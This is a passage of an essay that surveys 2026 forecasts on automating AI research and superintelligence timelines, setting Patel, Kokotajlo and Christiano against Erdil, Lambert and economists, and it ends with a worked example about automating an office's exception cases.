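In the summer of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who used AI every day at work, saw nothing like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using it daily. Practitioners usually make this complaint about outsiders, and Patel largely accepts it. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything. They can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't do the work of Patel's video editor, and Patel has argued for a year and a half that they are less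 useful because they learn poorly on the job.

Patel thinks that the difficulty of messy work won't delay the forecast, because agents don't have to master that work first. AI research has many results that a computer can measure, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so agents can get very good at it while remaining poor at editing video. They would then make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting models would be able to do the messy work too.

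This argument depends almost entirely on how much of an AI researcher's work is messy. Cindy Wu objected on X that improving a score is the easy part, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good general measures already exist, and that most improvements in training data came from better filtering and artificial data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without being experts in anything else. The results of METR's test-design task favour Wu, since designing a good test of AI is the kind of work Wu described. OpenAI's own account is mixed. It said in September that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but people still choose the priorities and decide which results to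 pursue.

AI researchers have changed their minds about how safe their job is. Epoch AI describes a 2022 survey in which 738 of them thought, on the whole, that machines might be able to do everything a truck driver does within 10 years, but that automating the last occupations would take about 80. Some named AI researcher as one of the last. Lambert (2026) reports in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that top researchers in industry now say AI will be better than them at their job within a few years. Because they are predicting their own replacement, they are harder to dismiss than economists with task lists. Lambert, also an AI researcher, suspects that they are judging from the engineering side of the work, where agents have improved fastest. Lambert expects AI to surpass people at engineering within a few years, but does not expect the models to become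 dramatically different in nature.

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives slightly better than even odds that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and believes that current limitations, including how much data models need to learn, will disappear fairly quickly after that. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year.

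Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed most about the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at over 50 percent.

Erdil's main reason for the forecast is doubt that AI can keep improving itself very far with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data, rather than the messiness of office work. Messy work mattered more in an earlier podcast, which *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes. Erdil then expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to transform economic growth, and the disagreement was partly about whether acting independently in the world is much harder for a machine than specialised skill. The two forecasts concern different events, but Erdil's timeline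 seems to have shortened considerably.

Patel's date of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 also conflict less than they appear to, because Patel's is for when AI can match experts and Erdil's is for when it has taken over the work. Both could be right if companies needed ten years to reorganise, and economists mostly expect such slow change. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different beliefs about the world, not just about AI.

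For the office with 1,000 cases, Patel's forecast implies that agents will be able to handle all 50 exceptions by about 2030. People would then do only the checking, which would take 11 percent of the original hours, for as long as the employer or a regulator insisted on it. Under Erdil's forecast, the agent might keep failing at some exceptions through the 2030s. But the company could use those years to redesign its forms, rewrite its contracts and move difficult cases to a shared team, so most of the office's jobs could disappear before an agent could do all of the work.
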